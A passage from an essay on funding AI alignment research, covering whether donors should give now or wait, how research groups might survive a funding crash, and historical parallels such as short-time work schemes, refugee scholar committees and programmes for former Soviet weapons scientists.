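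On these assumptions, if the field's budget will double in two years and the value of an extra unit will halve, a donor who waits must earn 41% a year to break even. A crash would favour waiting, because if the budget fell from 100 units to 52, each extra unit would be worth about 1.9 times as much as today. If the chance of such a crash is 10% and the budget would otherwise double, a unit of cash in reserve is worth 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.64 units spent today. If the budget would otherwise stay level, it is worth 1.09. The case for spending now therefore depends heavily on the wave of donations arriving. If the budget would double without a crash, the chance of a crash would have to exceed 35% before the reserve was the better use of the money.

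Anschell acknowledges that share prices may fall and that the wave may not come. If it doesn't, any groups that donors have built in anticipation of it will be short of money.

The economist Phil Trammell has long argued for patience. According to a comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, his argument is that we are probably not living at the most important time in history, and that if we aren't, it is better to save money for that time. The commenter adds that if people had listened to Trammell, they might have put aside much of the FTX money.

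Another commenter replied that the Future Fund had awarded only about $150 million to $200 million, and that creditors could have reclaimed much of what grantees saved. This is a good answer to the FTX example, because saving doesn't protect grantees if the money came from an unsound donor. But it doesn't show that a donor with secure wealth should spend everything now.

The same discussion compares giving to poor people today with investing for a century. At 7% a year, $1 million becomes $868 million by 2126. One commenter calculates that $1 million could save about 285 lives now at $3,500 each. If poor countries have by then become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life might cost $9 million, and the larger sum would save only 96. A defender of patience answered with a country that would otherwise stay poor for 200 years. If spending now has a 1% chance of starting growth,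 and spending the larger sum in 100 years has a 4% chance, the expected gains are

1% × 200 years = 2 and 4% × 100 years = 4.

Waiting is better in this case because the problem will still exist when the money arrives. The defender of waiting clarified that the advice was to delay some spending, not to stop giving to the poor.

Waiting to spend is harder to justify for alignment research, because the problem may have a deadline. Money saved for alignment is useless once AI systems become too powerful to correct. Trammell's first step could still apply if that moment is decades away. A shorter delay could also be worthwhile if AI agents make research much cheaper, or if researchers learn which methods deserve funding. But training people and building trust with AI companies take years, and a donor who waits can't make up that time later. Neither side has shown when the deadline is, so donors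 have to act on their own forecasts.

The richest donors face less of a trade-off between holding reserves and spending now than small grantmakers do. Someone who gives away 5% of a fortune each year can build a reserve by selling shares from the other 95%, without cutting any grants. A small grantmaker that raises and spends its money every year can save only by giving less in grants.

Donors who give early also need some savings. Lewars warns that a donor who gives once and can't give again the next year may do more harm than one who gives nothing. He advises donors to work out how much they can securely commit over two years. A donor who starts a group that costs 10 units a year could pay for the first year now and hold the second year's 10 units in cash, so that a fall in AI shares wouldn't reduce them.

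## What can be preserved when the money cannot be replaced?

Reserves and bridge funding can both run out. Suppose an alignment group of 20 people has enough money for four months and expects no new grant soon. If salaries are its only cost and everyone earns the same, it can pay for another 80 person-months of work. It could cut everyone's hours, keep a small core team, or move people to host organisations that pay part of their salaries.

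| Choice | Who is still working | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 20 people full-time | 4 months |
| Four-day week with 20% less pay | 20 people at 80% | 5 months |
| Half the hours for half the pay | 20 people at 50% | 8 months |
| Core of eight, with a month's pay for everyone who leaves | 8 people full-time | 8.5 months |
| Hosts pay half of each salary | 20 people full-time, in several places | 8 months |

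The table assumes that nobody resigns. Only the hosts bring in new money. Shorter hours spread the same 80 months of work over a longer period, which helps if a grant is likely to arrive in month six but not if none is coming.

A research group that loses its funding should first save whatever will soon disappear, is hard to rebuild and costs little to keep. Examples include access to a model that its developer is about to retire and files in a cloud account that the group will soon stop paying for. People are also hard to replace, but they cost far more to keep.

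### Do shorter hours keep people?

Several European governments subsidise shorter hours in a slump through short-time work schemes. Germany's scheme, Kurzarbeit, normally replaces 60% of lost net pay, or 67% for workers with children. Italy's main scheme for recessions replaces about 80% of lost earnings up to a cap, usually for 12 months.

Landais and Giupponi (2018), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, studied the Italian scheme during the long recession after 2008. A firm's eligibility depended on an old administrative code and on whether it had more than 15 employees, which let Landais and Giupponi compare similar firms within the same narrow industry. In the 2020 revision of the study, firms that used the scheme cut hours per employee by about 40% and had about 45% more employees than they would otherwise have had. The extra jobs were on permanent contracts, while the number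 of fixed-term employees fell. A similar scheme for research might therefore fail to protect the many junior staff on fixed-term contracts.

Both effects disappeared as soon as the support ended. Two to three years later, workers who had been on short hours were only slightly better off than similar workers who had lost their jobs at other firms. Workers at highly productive firms did better, but the least productive firms were about four times as likely to use the scheme as the most productive. The published version, *Subsidizing labour hoarding in recessions* (Landais and Giupponi, 2022), also concludes that such schemes can keep workers in weak firms when a shock lasts.

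The pattern was similar in Germany during the pandemic, although the effect was much smaller. *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work* (Kagerl, 2024) found that firms on Kurzarbeit in 2020 had about 3.5% more employees than similar firms without it. A year later the difference was close to zero, because unusually many people left once the support ended. Most of them moved straight to another job, perhaps because they saw the short hours as a sign that their employer was in trouble.

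Longer support doesn't seem to solve this problem. In 2012, Germany unexpectedly doubled the maximum period of short-time work support from six to 12 months. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) found no clear effect on whether workers were still at the same firm a year after their short hours began. Firms that missed the extension held down wages instead. Employers also tended to choose people for short-time work who were likely to stay anyway.

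Short hours can still be better for workers than losing their jobs. Angel and Böhs, in *Evaluation of COVID-19 Short-time Work*, found that Austrians who kept their jobs on short hours later did better in the labour market than comparable people who became unemployed, although a third of the subsidised jobs would have survived without help. *Short-time Work and Unemployment* found no significant harm to German workers from short hours in 2008–09 or the pandemic. In the crisis after reunification, short hours did harm workers' long-term prospects, though less than unemployment did.

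### Researchers with other offers

Shorter hours may work less well for researchers. Akst's *Furloughs for state school profs* reports that when American public universities imposed unpaid leave around 2009, most researchers could not easily pause their studies, so they did the same work for less money. An alignment group can stop an experiment more easily than a lab with live animals can, but its staff may also have better job offers.

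The University of California shows how much those offers matter. It introduced unpaid leave and pay cuts in 2009 after losing $813 million in state support over two years (Pitts, *Provost Pitts' Open Letter to the Faculty*, 2009). Yet less than 2% of tenured and tenure-track faculty resigned each year through 2010–11 (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Faculty Recruitment and Retention at the University of California*, 2012).

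But professors with other offers became harder to keep. eCampus News (2011) reported that firm outside offers to faculty at the university's Davis campus doubled to 61 in a year, while the share of recipients who stayed fell from 90% to 72%. That implies departures rose from about three to about 17. A Davis official said that other universities were recruiting partly because of uncertainty in the state, so the pay cuts were at most one of the causes.

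Unlike a tenured professor, an alignment researcher on half pay at a nonprofit has no secure job to return to when the cuts end, and an AI company may be offering several times as much pay. If the six people with the best offers leave the group of 20 at once, the other 14 can continue on half pay for more than 11 months, but other employers will have decided which six left.

A small pay cut is less likely to drive people away, but it makes the money last only a little longer. *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin* found that most recipients of unemployment insurance would have accepted a cut of 5% to 10% to save their jobs, and a third would have accepted 25%. A 10% cut would keep the group going for another 13 days, and a 25% cut for another 40. Shorter hours therefore make the most sense when a signed grant is a month or two late, or when a government replaces much of the lost pay. According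 to Landais and Giupponi, 26 US states ran such schemes in 2020, but employers hardly used them.

### Keeping a core team

Layoffs let a research group decide whom it keeps. *Why Firms Lay Off Workers Instead of Cutting Wages* (Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 survey of 3,013 Danish firms, in which employers agreed that this was an advantage over pay cuts. They feared that pay cuts would hurt morale and make people quit. But 90% also worried that they would lose skills through layoffs, and 75% that they couldn't find suitable replacements quickly.

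Delaying layoffs shortens the time a group can keep its core team. If the group lays off 12 people now and gives each a month's pay, the other eight can work for 8.5 months. If it waits a month, its money runs out seven months from now, and if it waits two, 5.5 months from now, so the core team loses six weeks for each month of delay. Waiting can still be worthwhile if a funder is about to decide on a large grant, but the group should set a deadline in advance.

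The core of eight should be people who could restart the group's work, and they may not be the researchers with the best publication records. It might include two researchers who have run several projects together, the engineer who maintains the testing system, and someone whom employees at an AI company trust. It should also include one or two junior people, who can learn from the others and may stay longer. A group that has dispersed completely would have nobody to train newcomers, but if each member of the core can train one a year, the group could have 16 people a year after its money returns and 20 during the second year.

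### The committees that placed dismissed scholars

A group that can no longer pay its people may be able to find them posts elsewhere. British and American organisations found posts for scholars on a large scale after April 1933, when the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities. Many of those scholars were in physical danger, so they were far worse off than a researcher whose grant has ended. But the practical problem was similar, because the organisations had to find hosts for more people than they could afford to pay.

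In Britain, 41 prominent academics and public figures launched the Academic Assistance Council in May 1933. The Council raised money and acted as a clearing house for jobs. According to Michael Cox, writing for the London School of Economics, applicants filled in a questionnaire about their expertise, former income, languages and preferred country. By the outbreak of war the Council, by then renamed, had helped at least 900 scholars.

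The Council's successor, Cara (2023), reports that the Council raised £100,000 between 1933 and 1939, worth about £4 million today. That is roughly £4,400 per scholar, far less than a year's salary. The Council could help so many people on this sum because it supported them only until they found posts, and some received mainly advice.

From 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, typically paid half the salary of a dismissed scholar if a university or research institution would employ them, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Refugee Scholar Program*. A second programme, which began in 1940, required scholars to be outstanding, in their productive years, out of a job and in some danger. They also had to be likely to improve American scholarship and have an assured teaching post for at least two years.

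The two programmes awarded aid to 303 scholars. Of the 89 in the second, 52 took up posts in the United States, while the rest could not leave Europe or declined the offer. Critics called the effort too limited and elitist. A foundation official had warned in 1940 that people would confuse a "hardboiled desire to save intellect" with the wish to rescue people in danger. A funder that rescues researchers today should decide whether it wants to preserve a field or relieve hardship, because the two aims would lead it to choose different people.

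Most applicants to such committees got nothing. The New York Public Library, which holds the records of the American Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars, counts about 6,000 appeals and 335 grants. Different committees often helped the same people, so their totals can't be added together.

According to JTA's *Exiled Scholars in 11 Countries Aided by Rockefeller Foundation*, about half of 1,639 dismissed scholars (835) had found posts abroad, but only about a quarter (432) had posts that seemed permanent. The figures don't show how many would have found posts without the committees.

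Personal contacts helped Jewish academics emigrate. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) estimated this effect using differences in when academics lost their posts. Those with more ties to colleagues who had emigrated in 1933 or 1934 were more likely to get out, and the early emigrants helped others reach the same destination. These ties weakened over time.

The alignment group could therefore approach its former colleagues first and try to place a few people early, who could then recommend the others. Hosts could more easily agree if the group offered to pay half of each salary. If hosts took only ten people and the group gave the other ten a month's pay, it could pay the half-salaries for 14 months. Placing people in pairs would also preserve some working relationships. Earlier research on bankrupt companies found that inventors who moved with former teammates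 became more productive.

Staff at host institutions may object, especially if the crash threatens their jobs too. British doctors kept most refugee doctors out of practice until the Second World War, and other professions also feared competition.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

The International Science and Technology Center brought work to scientists instead of relocating them. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* explains that governments established it in Moscow in 1992 to prevent a "brain drain" of former Soviet weapons scientists. Soros's emergency grants had let scientists choose their research, but the Center paid for specific peaceful projects. The United States looked for projects that would reduce the risk of weapons expertise spreading and employ as many senior weapons scientists as possible.

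By 2001 the United States had funded 590 projects in Russia and Ukraine, including work on cancer drugs and nuclear safety, according to the Office of Justice Programs (2001). The projects paid scientists $20 to $22 a day in cash. Congress had appropriated $227 million since 1994. About 6,500 senior weapons scientists worked on US-funded projects in 2000, between 9% and 22% of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000. Many did not work on the projects full-time, as the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) had already noted.

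These figures count the scientists who were paid, but they don't show how many of them would otherwise have sold their expertise or left research. The State Department also did not directly monitor the results of the work.

GAO found a more basic problem in a similar programme run by the US Department of Energy. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in 97 projects claimed no weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists who might otherwise emigrate. GAO criticised this because the programme was supposed to prevent the spread of weapons expertise. For a funder who wants to preserve research capacity, keeping young scientists would have been a success. Whichever goal the funder has, it must check who receives the money, because institutes will use it for their own priorities.

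An alignment group could look for a similar arrangement, such as a contract with a government institute to test a new model. If the contract covered half of everyone's salary, the group would last eight months, as long as it would with hosts, and its members could stay together. They would have to spend some of their time on what the institute wanted.

### What a closing team can save in its last weeks

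If the group can't stay together, it can still prepare its work for others. If all 20 people spent a week organising files and five of them spent two more weeks on handovers, the work would take about 7.5 person-months and shorten the group's runway by only 11 days. The plan below is an inference from the earlier cases of lost know-how, and its value for alignment research is untested.

A group losing its funding should first run any experiments that need a model its developer will soon withdraw, and save the raw outputs. It should ask AI companies to transfer access agreements to a host, because an agreement with the group may end when the group does. Unused computing credits may also expire. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing 50 terabytes for a year would cost $12,000, about one month of a researcher's pay.

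A useful release of code and data includes the exact software and model versions, all prompts, the results before anyone removed odd cases, and the rules for removing them. Some material, such as prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, may be unsafe to publish, and contracts may forbid releasing other files. The group can leave restricted material with a host and name someone to decide who may use it. It should settle ownership while it still has a director who can sign the papers.

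One page per failed experiment is enough to record what the team tried, what it expected, what happened and why it stopped. The most useful detail is whether the idea seemed wrong or the team ran out of time. AI agents can draft these pages from logs, but the people who ran the experiments need to correct the drafts.

During a handover, the successor should try to reproduce an important result from the files while someone from the original team watches without helping. Every question the successor has to ask points to something missing from the records. The two should then apply the method to a newer model, where neither knows the answer, and discuss how they interpret strange results. An AI agent can make the first attempt to reproduce the old result, which leaves more time for the discussion.

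Records preserve some things well, but others survive only if people continue to work together.

| What the group could lose | Good files | A two-week handover | Months of work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and raw results | Save them | Shows whether they still work | Adds little |
| Lessons from failed experiments | Save most of them | Fills gaps | Adds little |
| Details that matter without anyone realising | Save few of them | Reveals some, if the successor's result differs | Reveals more |
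| Judgement about strange results | Save very little | Passes on a little | Passes on much more |
| Trust with employees at AI companies | Can't save it | Allows an introduction | Lets a successor earn it |
| A pair's habits of working together | Can't save them | Can't save them | Preserves them if both people stay |

The group should therefore start handovers before its best people leave. If it can fund only one handover, it should choose a method that others are likely to need soon and that only one or two people know how to use.

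### When AI companies hire the team

An AI company may be able to hire researchers quickly, pay their full salaries and give them more computing power than a nonprofit can afford. If 12 of the group's 20 members join company alignment teams, they will keep using their skills and can teach new colleagues. The field would have no attrition by the usual measure.

A field that keeps all its researchers may still lose independent work. Suppose four outside groups of 20 people test AI models. If a company hires all of one group for its own alignment team, the field has as many researchers as before but a quarter fewer outside testers. An outside group can usually publish a result that embarrasses a company, while an employee may need the company's permission. Employees are also unlikely to spend much time testing a competitor's models for the public's benefit.

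The subject of the research may change too. After the federal cuts that Babina and colleagues studied, researchers received more private money, published less and produced more patents. A company might keep work that improves its products and drop slower research that any developer could use. It could also later move the researchers it hired to product teams, and the field would then lose their skills as well as their independence.

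Researchers can protect some of their public work before they accept a job at a company. They can release finished code while they still have the right to, and they can ask the company to let them publish papers already in progress and spend a few hours a month answering their successors' questions. They will have more bargaining power if they negotiate as a group while they still have several months of pay left. Anyone discussing a job with a company should stop evaluating its models, because the prospect of an offer could influence their judgement.

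A company could also employ a researcher for a year and guarantee that they can return to independent work. An outside organisation would need to have a job for them at the end, and researchers who hoped to go back to the company might be reluctant to criticise it.

In a crash, AI companies may have no jobs to offer. If the group does have a choice, it could keep its independent testers as the core of eight and help the other 12 find company jobs. If those 12 could start at once and agreed to give up their month's pay, the core could continue for 10 months instead of 8.5.
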